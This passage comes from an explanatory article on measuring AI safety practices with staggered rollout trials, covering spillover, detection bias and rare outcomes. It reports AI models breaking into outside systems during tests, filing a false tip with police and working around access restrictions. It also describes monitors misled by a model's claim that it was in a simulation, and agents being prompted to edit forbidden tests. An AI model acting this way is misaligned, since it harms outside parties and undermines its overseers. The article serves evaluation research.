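$$\text{TTE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i(\mathbf{1}) - Y_i(\mathbf{0})\big)$$

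The bold 1 means that all $n$ units have the treatment, and the bold 0 means that none do. A vertical comparison of adopters with waiting teams estimates the total effect only if teams don't affect each other. In an AI company, teams could affect each other in several ways, and this can bias the estimate in either direction.

Shared code is probably the most common way for one team's review step to affect other teams. When a reviewer refuses a dangerous request, an engineer may fix the shared library that led to it, which benefits every team using the library. A shared model can also spread the benefit if the company retrains it on refused requests. Suppose each team would average four incidents a quarter without the step, and the step prevents one of them in each team that has it. Suppose also that the shared fixes prevent another half an incident per team once all 12 teams are covered.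 In quarter 3, with half the teams covered and half the fixes made, waiting teams average 3.75 incidents and adopters 2.75. The vertical comparison, between adopters and waiting teams in the same quarter, gives one incident prevented per team in every quarter, although the full rollout prevents 1.5.

Staff who change teams also make the step look less effective than it is. An engineer who moves from a covered team to a waiting one loses the approval screen but may keep the habit of checking what an agent is about to do. If such habits prevent 0.3 incidents in the average waiting team, the comparison gives 0.7 incidents prevented per team instead of one.

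When the same reviewers serve both the teams that have the step and those still waiting for it, the estimated effect may be too high or too low, depending on what the reviewers do. Suppose the company borrows reviewers from waiting teams, and those teams' agents then get less attention and cause half an extra incident per team. A step that prevents one incident per team will appear to prevent 1.5. If the reviewers instead warn their own teams about the requests they have been refusing, and this prevents half an incident per team, the estimate drops to 0.5. Reviewers may also run out of time as the rollout grows. If they check requests carefully for three teams in quarter 2 but approve them unread for 12 teams in quarter 5, an accurate result from the early quarters will overstate what the full rollout achieves.

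The most dangerous case is one in which covered teams hand their risky work to teams that don't yet have the step. Suppose the step prevents nothing, but each covered team passes on the work that causes one of its incidents each quarter, spread evenly over the waiting teams. In quarter 5 nobody is left to take it, and the work goes back to where it came from:

| Incidents per team | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
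|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with the step | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Teams still waiting | 4 | 4.33 | 5 | 7 | – |
| Apparent number prevented | – | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | – |
| Whole company | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

Under the constant-effect model, this useless step would appear to prevent 2.4 incidents per team per quarter. Only the bottom row shows that the step is useless, and in a real company a background trend would make that row harder to interpret too. It would help to record where risky work goes, including work sent to contractors or to departments that will never have the step. *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* (2026), which deals mainly with staggered rollouts, separates the effect on units eligible for a treatment from the effect on ineligible units.

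### Merging teams and leaving gaps

If the invented company knows which teams share code and reviewers, it can merge them into larger clusters that adopt together. Suppose the 12 teams form six closely connected pairs, which adopt in three sequences of two pairs each. Most of the spillover then happens inside a cluster, where it counts as part of the effect. But with fewer clusters, drawing lots can produce only 90 different orders instead of 369,600, and an unlucky draw matters more.

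Merging also makes spillover harder to study. *Estimating Treatment and Spillover Effects with the Ego-Cluster Experimental Design* (2026) explains why well-separated clusters, which are best for estimating the total effect, are bad for estimating spillover. If a team always adopts the step at the same time as everyone it works with, the company never observes a team without the step whose neighbours have it. The company also shouldn't run its trial only in isolated teams, because the result might not hold for connected ones.

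A buffer period leaves out the weeks around each adoption, when reviewers are still learning and neighbouring teams may be lending staff. In the invented trial, dropping each team's first quarter with the step removes 12 of the 30 team-quarters in which the step was in use. Vertical comparisons remain only in quarter 3, with three covered teams against six waiting, and in quarter 4, with six against three. That is a lot of data to lose, so a shorter buffer of two or three weeks would be better if the company dates its incidents precisely. A buffer helps with temporary disruption, but not with a shared library that stays fixed or risky work that stays with another team.

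Some studies use distance as the buffer. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) examines how community health centres affected death rates as they spread across American counties. To estimate the total effect, it limits the comparison group to counties that never got a centre and lay outside a 75-mile radius of exposure. The nearest equivalent in a company would be waiting teams that share no code, reviewers or managers with any team that has adopted the practice, but a company may have no such teams.

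### Measuring spillover

Another approach is to randomise twice, as in the two-stage design that Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran proposed in 2008. The experimenter randomly assigns each cluster a share to be treated, then randomly chooses who within the cluster is treated. A trial in Honduras, *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, used this design with villages as the clusters and households within them. Comparing untreated households in treated villages with households in untreated villages shows the spillover.

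Suppose the invented company's teams have 10 engineers each, and engineers in teams without the step cause an average of 0.4 incidents each per quarter. In teams where a random half of the engineers have the step, those with it average 0.2 and those without it average 0.3. In these half-covered teams, the step directly prevents 0.1 incidents per engineer (0.3 minus 0.2), and spillover prevents another 0.1 (0.4 minus 0.3). These estimates could still be wrong, because analyses of such trials usually assume that nothing passes between clusters, as *A General Exposure-Mapping-Agnostic Framework for Causal Inference under Interference* (2026) notes. The Honduran researchers made that assumption about their villages.

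Cortez and colleagues showed that a staggered rollout can reveal the total effect even when nobody knows who influences whom. They look at the average outcome of the whole population as the treated share rises and extrapolate to a share of one. If each unit's adoption simply adds its own influence, the average follows a straight line, and two measurements are enough:

$$\widehat{\text{TTE}} = \frac{\bar{Y}(p) - \bar{Y}(0)}{p}$$

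Here $\bar{Y}(p)$ is the average outcome when a randomly chosen share $p$ has the treatment. In the shared-code example, the company's average falls from 4 incidents per team in quarter 1 to 3.625 in quarter 2, when 25% of the teams have the step. Dividing the change, −0.375, by the share, 0.25, gives −1.5, which is the full effect that the vertical comparison missed. In the example where covered teams hand off their risky work, the company's average does not change, and the method correctly gives zero.

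The influences may interact. For instance, a waiting team might change its habits only when two of its neighbours have both adopted the practice. If interactions involve groups of up to $\beta$ units, the line becomes a polynomial of degree $\beta$, which takes $\beta + 1$ measurements to fit. If the rollout proceeds in equal steps up to a treated share $p$, the variance of the estimate scales as $(\beta/p)^{2\beta}$. For an extrapolation from a half-finished rollout, this factor is 4 when $\beta$ is 1 and 256 when $\beta$ is 2. *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference* (2024) finds that grouping connected units may improve the estimate if the experimenter knows something about the connections.

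For an AI company, the bigger problem is that the basic method assumes no background trend. Suppose the step does nothing, but newer models cut incidents by 0.5 per team each quarter. The company's average is 3.5 in quarter 2, and the formula wrongly estimates that the step prevented two incidents per team. Cortez and colleagues suggest subtracting the change among units that are still untreated, provided that many of them remain untreated throughout. But spillover reaches those units too, so the subtraction removes part of the effect the method is meant to measure. A stepped wedge runs until everyone is treated, when no extrapolation is needed and comparing quarter 5 with quarter 1 is just a before-and-after study.

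Spillover that reaches every team equally therefore can't be separated from a background trend, but uneven spillover can be, because the random order decides which waiting teams have neighbours that adopt early. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a test based on this idea. The test selects units whose own status stays the same between two stages of a rollout, and checks whether changes in their outcomes track how many of their connections are treated. It then shuffles the treatments of the other units many times to see how often chance alone produces as strong a pattern. A wrong guess about who is connected to whom weakens the test but does not invalidate it. In the invented trial, the test could compare waiting teams that share a reviewer with an adopter to waiting teams that don't, though with nine waiting teams it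 would detect only large spillover.

An estimate that changes as the rollout proceeds is a cruder warning sign. Han and colleagues describe a LinkedIn experiment in which the apparent benefit shrank as more units were treated, plausibly because the treated units competed with one another. When covered teams hand off their risky work, the apparent benefit grows instead, from 1.33 to 4. But it could also grow because teams get better at using the step, so the company would have to check where the work went before drawing a conclusion.

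### A coin flip before each action

Software can switch an approval screen on for one action and off for the next. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomised review in this way within individual runs of AI agents. Whenever an agent proposed a tool call, such as cancelling a customer's order, their software paused the call and, with equal probability, either let it through or sent it to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, for review. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or, in the customer-service test, suggest a question for the customer. The agent then carried on, and the software randomised again at the next call.

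Actions within a run obviously affect each other, since a refused cancellation changes everything the agent does afterwards. Sawarni and colleagues make that influence part of the effect. They define the effect of reviewing one action as

$$b(h;\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_t(1;\pi) - Y_t(0;\pi) \mid H_t = h\,\right]$$

where $H_t$ is everything recorded before the coin flip at point $t$, $Y_t(1;\pi)$ is the run's final outcome if the action is reviewed, and $Y_t(0;\pi)$ is the outcome if it is not. The rule $\pi$ says how to treat later actions, and different rules give different effects. One estimate keeps flipping the coin for later actions, and another leaves them all unreviewed. A third quantity, the policy gain, compares always reviewing a given kind of action with never reviewing anything.

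The effects of reviewing single actions may not add up to the effect of reviewing all of them. Suppose an agent makes two database changes in each run, and reviewing either one would catch the same mistake. Without any review, 20% of runs end in an incident, and with at least one review, 5% do. Reviewing the first change prevents 15 incidents per 100 runs if nobody reviews the second. It prevents only 7.5 if a coin flip decides whether the second is reviewed, because half the time the second review would have caught the mistake anyway. Always reviewing both changes prevents 15 incidents per 100 runs, but a company that added up the effects of each review on its own would expect 30.

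Sawarni and colleagues tested review on two benchmarks. In one, τ-bench Retail, an agent handles simulated customers' orders, and the outcome was whether it completed the task. They did 2,280 randomised runs with each of two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls that read data raised the success rate, and so did reviewing calls that changed data. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read calls had almost no effect on average, although reviewing lookups of account details helped. They also checked their method by running nine review policies directly for GPT-5 nano, 456 times each. All nine did better than never reviewing, and for eight of them the measured gain fell inside the interval predicted from the randomised runs.

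ToolSandbox, a benchmark that simulates a phone, has 33 tools, and Sawarni and colleagues estimated the effect of reviewing each of 49 groups of actions. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls about time and calculations raised the score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, the estimated gain from reviewing calls to a tool that builds timestamps was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). With 49 groups, two or three such intervals would exclude zero by chance even if review had no effect, so the timestamp result still needs to be confirmed. Sawarni and colleagues give a similar caution and recommend separate trials of the tools that look promising.

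The experiment on a third benchmark randomised an attack instead of a safeguard. ImpossibleBench gives a coding agent tests that may contradict each other, and the rules forbid editing them. After a failed attempt, the agent (Qwen3.5 Flash) received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules. Across 1,218 runs, the note encouraging violations raised the rate of detected violations by 9.4 percentage points when the agent had one attempt left (interval 2.9 to 15.9) and by 3.3 points after the first failure (interval 0.6 to 6.1). These intervals overlap too much to show that agents become more vulnerable as attempts run out. There is stronger evidence that the effect depends on the agent's progress. The note added 5.7 points when at least 80% of the tests were passing and 0.3 points when fewer than half were. A company with limited reviewers might therefore watch agents most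 closely when they have almost finished.

The two review experiments measured whether agents did their jobs, but an agent can finish a task while breaking a safety rule. The method would work equally well with incidents as the outcome, but serious incidents are rare, so it would need many more runs. The method also assumes that one run does not affect another, which is easy to arrange in a simulation that starts afresh each time. In a live service, a customer whose cancellation is refused may return in a new session, and many reviews in one session can delay reviews in the next. The method allows any known probability of review strictly between zero and one, so a company could review 95% of database deletions and still learn something from the rest.

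### Teams made of agents

Some practices only make sense for a whole team, such as putting one member in charge of safety. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* with teams made entirely of AI agents. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, and the study covered five models. The unit was the whole team, and separate runs had no contact, so any influence between agents stayed within a team. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

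In one task, the team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The team was told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. In the other, it built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views, and these goals also conflicted. Teams generally gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent, but the safety gap on the recommender was only 3 points.

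To name a safety lead, the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished system, with authority to change any file. The table gives the average gain in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points across the five models:

| Change to the team | Sepsis: cases caught | Recommender: articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
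| Written safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Both | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The averages combine very different results. On the sepsis task, a safety lead added 79 points with Mythos Preview and nothing with Opus 4.1. Several forms of review, including safety-focused review, did not reliably help on either task, which is relevant to any company planning to build a review step.

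Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, notice harm or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically account for 76% of the safety lead's gain on the sepsis task, but they explain little on the recommender. Nobody randomised the behaviours, so the evidence that they caused the gain is weaker than the evidence for the gain itself. Treating more patients is also an easy way to raise the sepsis score. A program that treated everyone would catch every case, at $4,000 a patient, so part of the gain may come from caution rather than better checking.

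### From agents to engineers

Experiments like these can answer in days a question that a stepped wedge takes more than a year to study. A team of agents gets no advance notice that it will adopt the practice next quarter, and no habits carry over from one run to the next. The experimenter can repeat the experiment when a new model arrives, which matters because the effects differ so much between models. If the practice is automated, with one model reviewing another's actions, the results may apply almost directly, provided the models and tasks resemble those in use.

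These results transfer less well once people are involved. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, points out that software can make a rule binding on agents, where a human organisation has to rely on compliance. An agent cannot read a document it has no access to, but a human reviewer told not to look might look anyway. Waites built a writing system on this principle, and one of its agents checked drafts against their sources and judged 52% of them fabricated. The system ran without a comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the structure helped, but the distinction matters when applying results from agents to people. GPT-6 Luna examined every call it was sent, whereas human reviewers get tired of approving requests, and a safety lead may be on holiday or afraid to overrule a manager. The results of the checklist studies depended on this difference between having a practice and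 using it.

Experiments on agents can still help choose what to test on people. The invented company could try ten versions of the review step on simulated tasks and take the best one to its 12 teams. During the real rollout, it could also randomise when each team gets the step and whether reviewers see a quarter or three-quarters of its agents' requests, then choose that share of requests at random. If unreviewed requests cause fewer incidents in the teams with more review, engineers have probably become more careful about what they ask their agents to do, an effect that no experiment on agents alone could find.

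## Counting incidents when the practice changes what is noticed

Whatever the invented company randomises, somebody has to count the incidents, and so far the example has assumed that the company notices all of them. In practice it counts only what its staff and tools notice. The detection rate is the share of incidents that they notice and record:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{incidents that occur} \times \text{detection rate}$$

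Suppose the 4 incidents a quarter in an untreated team are only the recorded ones, and the team actually has 10 and notices 40% of them. The review step cuts the true number to 7, but reviewers spot mistakes that nobody used to see, so the detection rate rises to 80% and the team records 5.6. The step then appears to add 1.6 incidents a quarter, although it actually prevents 3.

A random order of adoption doesn't help, because the step itself causes the rise in detection. Adopters record more incidents than waiting teams in every quarter, and a larger trial would only make the wrong answer more precise. With $\lambda$ for the true number of incidents, $d$ for the detection rate, and subscripts 1 and 0 for teams with and without the step, the ratio of recorded incidents is

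$$\frac{R_1}{R_0} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0} \times \frac{d_1}{d_0} = 0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$$

A step that prevents 30% of incidents will look harmful if it also multiplies the detection rate by more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43. For a company that noticed 40% of its incidents before the step, this happens if it notices more than 57% afterward. The risk is much smaller for a company that already notices 90%, since its detection rate can rise by only a ninth.

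Other practices make people report fewer incidents. Suppose a course on agent permissions ends with a warning that managers will discipline anyone whose agent breaks a rule. Engineers still have 10 incidents a quarter, but the share they report drops from 40% to 25%. The team now records 2.5 incidents instead of 4, so the course appears to have prevented more than a third of incidents, though it prevented none. The same worry arose in Avon and Somerset, where police officers filled in the forms on their own use of force. Overrating a practice in this way is probably the more dangerous error, because a company will investigate a practice that seems to cause incidents but may not question one that seems to prevent them.

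### Incidents that surface late

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had found three of them by the end of July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR, staff identified transcripts that this selection had missed and discovered a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic then ran a first check on about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the check flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

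Milder incidents were still coming to light in October, when Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, though Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had done minimal harm.

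According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), a Claude model submitted an invented tip on 18 July through a Philadelphia police form for tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators.

Delays like these can distort a trial. A company that closed its count for the first quarter of 2026 in April would have missed Anthropic's January incident. The distortion is worse if the practice shortens the delay. If teams with a monitoring tool find their incidents within days and teams still waiting for it take three months, an analysis at the end of quarter 4 will omit most of the waiting teams' latest incidents, and the tool will look harmful. The company should assign each incident to the quarter in which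 it happened and allow the same time after each quarter for incidents to surface, perhaps six months, though even that might have been too short for the January incident.

### Deciding what counts

The false tip may not count as an incident if an incident must cause harm or break a stated safety rule. Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, type in personal details or make destructive submissions. But, as ABC News reported, the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The spam filter prevented most of the harm.

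A trial needs a fixed definition of an incident because a new practice often brings new rules. After the July disclosures, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asked outside testers to state in every prompt what a model may and may not do. An action that broke no stated rule before such a change may break one afterwards, so the same behaviour would produce more incidents. The invented company should therefore write one list of rules before the trial and judge every team's agents by it, including agents that have never received those rules.

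People may also change their minds about what happened. In July, Anthropic described the three break-ins it then knew about as closer to operational failures. Six weeks later, after a more thorough analysis, it attributed them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. That change was reasonable, but a company that revises its criteria during a stepped-wedge trial has to reassess the earlier events too, because most of the early team-quarters are without the practice.

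A review step also creates a new kind of event, the refused request. Suppose a team's agents make 10 forbidden database changes a quarter. After the step is added, they propose 12, partly because agents retry after a refusal, and reviewers stop nine. Attempted violations have risen by 20%, while completed violations have fallen by 70%. The company should record both, because completed violations show how much harm gets through and attempts show what might happen without the reviewers. Counting tasks with at least one attempted violation, rather than every attempt, keeps retries from inflating the figure.

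*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports attempted and completed violations in a simulated bank that limited transfers to $1,000. The software blocked forbidden transfers in some runs and allowed them in others. On prompts that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1, an older open-weight model, attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked them and completed one in 41% of cases when it allowed them. Yu and colleagues conclude that counting only completed violations underestimates the risk. This is right in principle, but their two figures are a poor measure of the gap between attempts and completed violations because they come from separate runs. When the software allowed violations, nothing should have stopped an attempt from succeeding, so either the model behaved differently in the two conditions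 or the software scored its behaviour differently.

The number of incidents also depends on how much work the agents do, so the company could count incidents per unit of activity. The choice of unit can make the same risk look large or small. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions, or single model responses. If an agent session takes 100 completions, up to about 1% of sessions could include a violation.

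A practice can also change the amount of activity. If slow reviews lead the invented company's agents to do half as much work and have half as many incidents, the count per team falls by half, but the rate per session stays the same. If the review step makes agents double-check everything, they may take twice as many actions and have the same number of incidents, which halves the rate per action. The number of tasks people request is a better denominator than the number of actions agents take, though slow reviews may discourage requests too. Reporting the count per team alongside the rate is safest.

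Sometimes a company stops the activity that could cause incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is a sensible precaution, but a fall in web incidents during those evaluations will not be evidence that the monitoring works.

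### Making detection the same in every team

The most direct remedy is to count incidents with a tool that works identically in teams with and without the practice. To test a monitoring tool, for example, the invented company can run it in all 12 teams from the first quarter, storing what it finds without alerting anyone or blocking anything. A team then adopts the practice by switching on the alerts. If the tool catches 80% of incidents throughout, it will record 8 in an average waiting team and 5.6 in an average adopter, which gives the correct 30% reduction. The company can calculate this percentage without knowing the detection rate, as long as the rate is the same in both groups.

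*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that blocks malicious or irrelevant requests to Uber's customer-facing agents. After deployment, the filter first runs in "shadow mode", observing live requests without blocking them. Uber uses this period to improve the filter's description of legitimate requests. A trial could use the same arrangement to measure incidents before the filter starts blocking requests.

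The measuring tool must stay the same during the trial. In tests by Pal and colleagues, a generic guardrail based on a language model detected 57.3% of requests outside an agent's intended purpose, and Uber's filter detected 93.5%. Switching from the guardrail to Uber's filter would raise the recorded number of these requests by 63% even if customers' requests had not changed. A company that wants to upgrade its tool partway through can run the new version on stored logs from earlier quarters.

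A tool that has been monitoring silently counts incidents less reliably once its alerts are turned on. Engineers may learn what triggers the alerts and reword their instructions without making their agents any safer. If there are still 10 incidents but the detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, the tool will record six instead of eight and appear to have reduced incidents by a quarter. Models can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found in tests that new monitors that read a model's stated reasoning would have missed the most serious of its break-ins, because they treated the model's insistence that it was in a simulation as true. The company's live blocking monitors caught such behaviour reliably. A second tool that never alerts the teams is therefore a better way to count incidents than the tool on trial.

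Recording incidents and doing nothing about them is uncomfortable. The company needs a rule, written in advance, for when staff will step in, including for any incident that the law requires it to report. Each intervention gives a waiting team some of the benefit of the practice, which makes the estimated effect smaller. Human review is also hard to run silently, because the company would have to pay reviewers to watch mistakes happen. It could use an automated monitor to count incidents instead.

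Auditors can read a random sample of logs, taking the same share from every team. They can also use the sample to estimate the detection rate. If auditors find 50 incidents in waiting teams, and staff had already recorded 20 of them, the rate is about 40%. The estimate will be too high if auditors and staff tend to miss the same well-hidden incidents.

Random audits find very few incidents. Suppose each invented team runs 10,000 agent sessions a quarter, and 10 of them contain an incident until the review step reduces that to 7. Auditors who sampled 1% of the sessions would read 6,000 logs over the trial and find about five incidents. A more efficient method is to run an automated check on every session, read whatever it flags, and read a random sample of the rest to see what it missed. Anthropic's first check narrowed its 481 million transcripts to the 1.9% that Claude then reviewed. Before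 the summer's incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

Audits also depend on logs, and the practice may change what gets logged. Engineers who expect a review might have their agents keep fuller records, or move their riskiest work to a system that doesn't keep any.

Assessors who decide whether an event was an incident shouldn't know whether the team had adopted the practice. The Norwegian checklist trial lacked this protection. A company can remove dates, approval messages and reviewers' names from its logs, and shuffle events from different quarters so that a gradual change in the assessors' standards affects both groups alike. Assessors will still be able to infer from some logs whether the practice was in use. For example, when an agent stops halfway through a task and proposes something safer, an assessor can guess that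 a reviewer refused the first request.

Blinding makes the judgements fairer, but doesn't affect which events reach the assessors. If adopters report 5.6 incidents and waiting teams report 4, assessors may correctly confirm them all, and the comparison would be as misleading as before. Assessors can also make mistakes when they have too much to check. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid automated warnings about flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. By spring 2026, problems with these environments were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. In a trial of a monitoring tool, most of the warnings would come from teams that have it, so overworked assessors would dismiss more of those teams' incidents and make the tool look better than it is.

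### Planted tests

Another way to learn the detection rate is to plant incidents. The invented company could plant 20 dangerous requests in each team's work every quarter and withdraw them before they take effect. If teams without the review step notice 8 of the 20, and teams with it notice 16, the detection rates are 40% and 80%. Dividing the recorded incidents by these rates gives the true numbers, 10 and 7.

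This works only if planted incidents are as hard to notice as real ones. If they are easier to notice, teams might catch 60% of them without the step and 90% with it. The corrected numbers would be 6.7 and 6.2, and most of the step's estimated benefit would disappear. The correction is also imprecise when tests are few. A 40% detection rate measured on 60 planted requests has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so 4 recorded incidents could mean between 7.6 and 14.5 real ones.

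Organisations can also use failures on planted tests as the outcome, as many already do with fake phishing emails that try to trick employees into clicking a link. Anyone who clicks gets an immediate lesson on spotting such emails. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), analysed a randomised trial of these lessons among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The trial assigned individuals to five parallel groups, rather than using a stepped wedge, and ran eight monthly rounds of emails in 2023. In four groups, employees who clicked got a lesson, which was either static or interactive and either generic or about the email they had clicked on. In the control group, employees who clicked saw only an error page.

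The organisation sent ten different emails, in four different orders within each group. Varying the order mattered because 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. An organisation that sent the vacation message before a course and the password message afterwards could credit a worthless course with a fall of 29 percentage points in the click rate. The lessons reduced the average click rate across the ten emails by only 1.7 points, from just under 14% in the control group to about 12%, and lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5% (95% interval 5.0% to 13.7%).

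The effect was small partly because people hardly looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Among employees assigned interactive lessons, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who hadn't. But they chose to complete it, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself probably helped, because completing a static lesson brought no such improvement. That comparison only partly addresses the concern, since working through an interactive quiz takes more patience than clicking a button at the bottom of a page.

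Even with planted tests, failures were hard to count in the trial. In two of the early months, Microsoft's email software opened some of the links automatically, which looked like employees clicking, so Ho and colleagues removed every click from a Microsoft address. In the third and fourth months, wrongly configured software quarantined nearly all the test emails to one of the four control subgroups. The researchers excluded that subgroup's data for the affected month because including it would have made the control group look unusually careful and the lessons look less useful than they were.

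The invented company would face similar problems if it planted dangerous requests. It would have to check that each request reached the team and that an automatic filter hadn't stopped it first. It should also vary the requests and rotate them among teams, as the hospital did with its emails, because engineers will warn each other about any they recognise.

### When the worst outcomes are too rare to count

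A trial may end without any case of the harm a company most wants to prevent, such as an agent destroying a customer's data. The company then has to rely on something more common, such as failures on tests or near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't.

It isn't enough that teams with more near misses also have more disasters. For near misses to replace severe harm as the outcome of a trial, the practice's whole effect on severe harm has to show up in them. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition of this kind for medical trials in 1989:

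$$P(\text{severe harm} \mid S, X) = P(\text{severe harm} \mid S)$$

$S$ is the substitute outcome, here the number of near misses, and $X$ is 1 if the team has the practice and 0 if it doesn't. Once we know how many near misses a team had, knowing whether it had the practice should not change our estimate of its risk of severe harm.

This condition can fail when near misses differ in how dangerous they are. For example, suppose a company has 100 near misses a year. Ninety come from careless commands, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing severe harm, and 10 come from agents getting around a restriction, each with a 1 in 20 chance. Together they would cause an average of 0.59 severe incidents a year. A new confirmation screen prevents 60 of the careless commands and none of the others. Near misses fall by 60%, but expected severe incidents fall by only 10%, to 0.53 a year. The company would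 do better to report the two kinds separately and give more weight to the dangerous one.

In a worse example from medicine, doctors used to give some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many such beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

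Clicks on fake phishing emails are also a substitute measure, since the hospital's aim is to prevent break-ins. If an attacker sends the same email to 20 employees, needs only one to click, and each has an independent 14% chance of clicking, the attacker succeeds 95% of the time. If lessons cut each employee's chance to 12%, the attacker still succeeds 92% of the time. The click rate falls by about a seventh, but the hospital is hardly any safer from this kind of attack.

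AI models may also behave differently when they think they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not reveal the behaviour seen in its four break-ins. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, but it built one afterwards. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the most serious break-in, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

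These results may not mean that the newer models are less than half as dangerous. The test identified Mythos 5 as the worst model, which is mildly encouraging, but the test's designers already knew about its break-in. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might have stopped if the targets had been real. But Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated the same thing while attacking real systems. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these results to the real world.

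Once a company knows which tests its models or staff are failing, it may fix those failures without fixing much else. It can guard against this by hiding some test cases from everyone who designs the practice, takes the training or builds the models' training data. Anthropic did something similar when it measured biased reasoning with an evaluation it had kept out of training. If a team improves on the familiar cases but not on the hidden ones, it has probably only learned to pass the test.

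## Incident rates that change while the trial runs

Even if the invented company counts every incident correctly, a background trend can make a useful practice look harmful, because most of the team-quarters with the practice come late. Suppose that incidents in teams without the step rise from 4 to 8 a quarter as the company gives its agents more work, and that the step prevents one incident per team per quarter as soon as it starts:

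| Incidents per team (number of teams) | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the step | 4 (12) | 5 (9) | 6 (6) | 7 (3) | – |
| With the step | – | 4 (3) | 5 (6) | 6 (9) | 7 (12) |

The 30 team-quarters with the step average 6 incidents and the 30 without it average 5, so the step appears to add one incident per team-quarter when it actually prevents one. Comparing teams within the same quarter gives the right answer every time.

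The error can also make a practice look too good. If incidents fall from 8 to 4 per team-quarter because models are improving, and the practice does nothing, team-quarters with the practice average 5 incidents and those without it average 7. The practice then appears to prevent two incidents per team-quarter even though it has no effect.

In both examples the pooled comparison is wrong by twice the quarterly change, because the team-quarters with the step come, on average, two quarters later than those without it. Splitting the same 15 months into more, shorter periods barely helps, because with $Q$ sequences and $Q+1$ periods the average gap is $(Q+2)/3$ periods, which is always more than a third of the trial.

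Something similar happened in a trial of 10 midwifery teams, the case study in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*. The trial, which covered 2,864 women in 2012, tested whether training midwives led more women to have a membrane sweep, a procedure meant to reduce the need to induce labour. The training appeared to help, but the estimated effect changed direction after adjustment for calendar time. The same paper reports that only 17 of 32 published stepped-wedge trials had clearly adjusted their main result for time.

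Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2016), in *Analysis of the cross-sectional stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*, recommend adjusting for the background trend whether or not it is statistically significant. The advice is sound because a small trial can easily miss a trend large enough to bias its result. With 12 teams, a drift of 0.25 incidents a quarter could go undetected and still shift the pooled comparison by half an incident.

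### The standard model, term by term

The usual way to adjust is to fit the constant-effect model of Hussey and Hughes. To describe the incidents that a team actually records, and not just the expected number, the model needs a residual, $e_{ij}$, for whatever the other terms leave unexplained:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \beta_j + \theta X_{ij} + \alpha_i + e_{ij}$$

| Term | What the model assumes |
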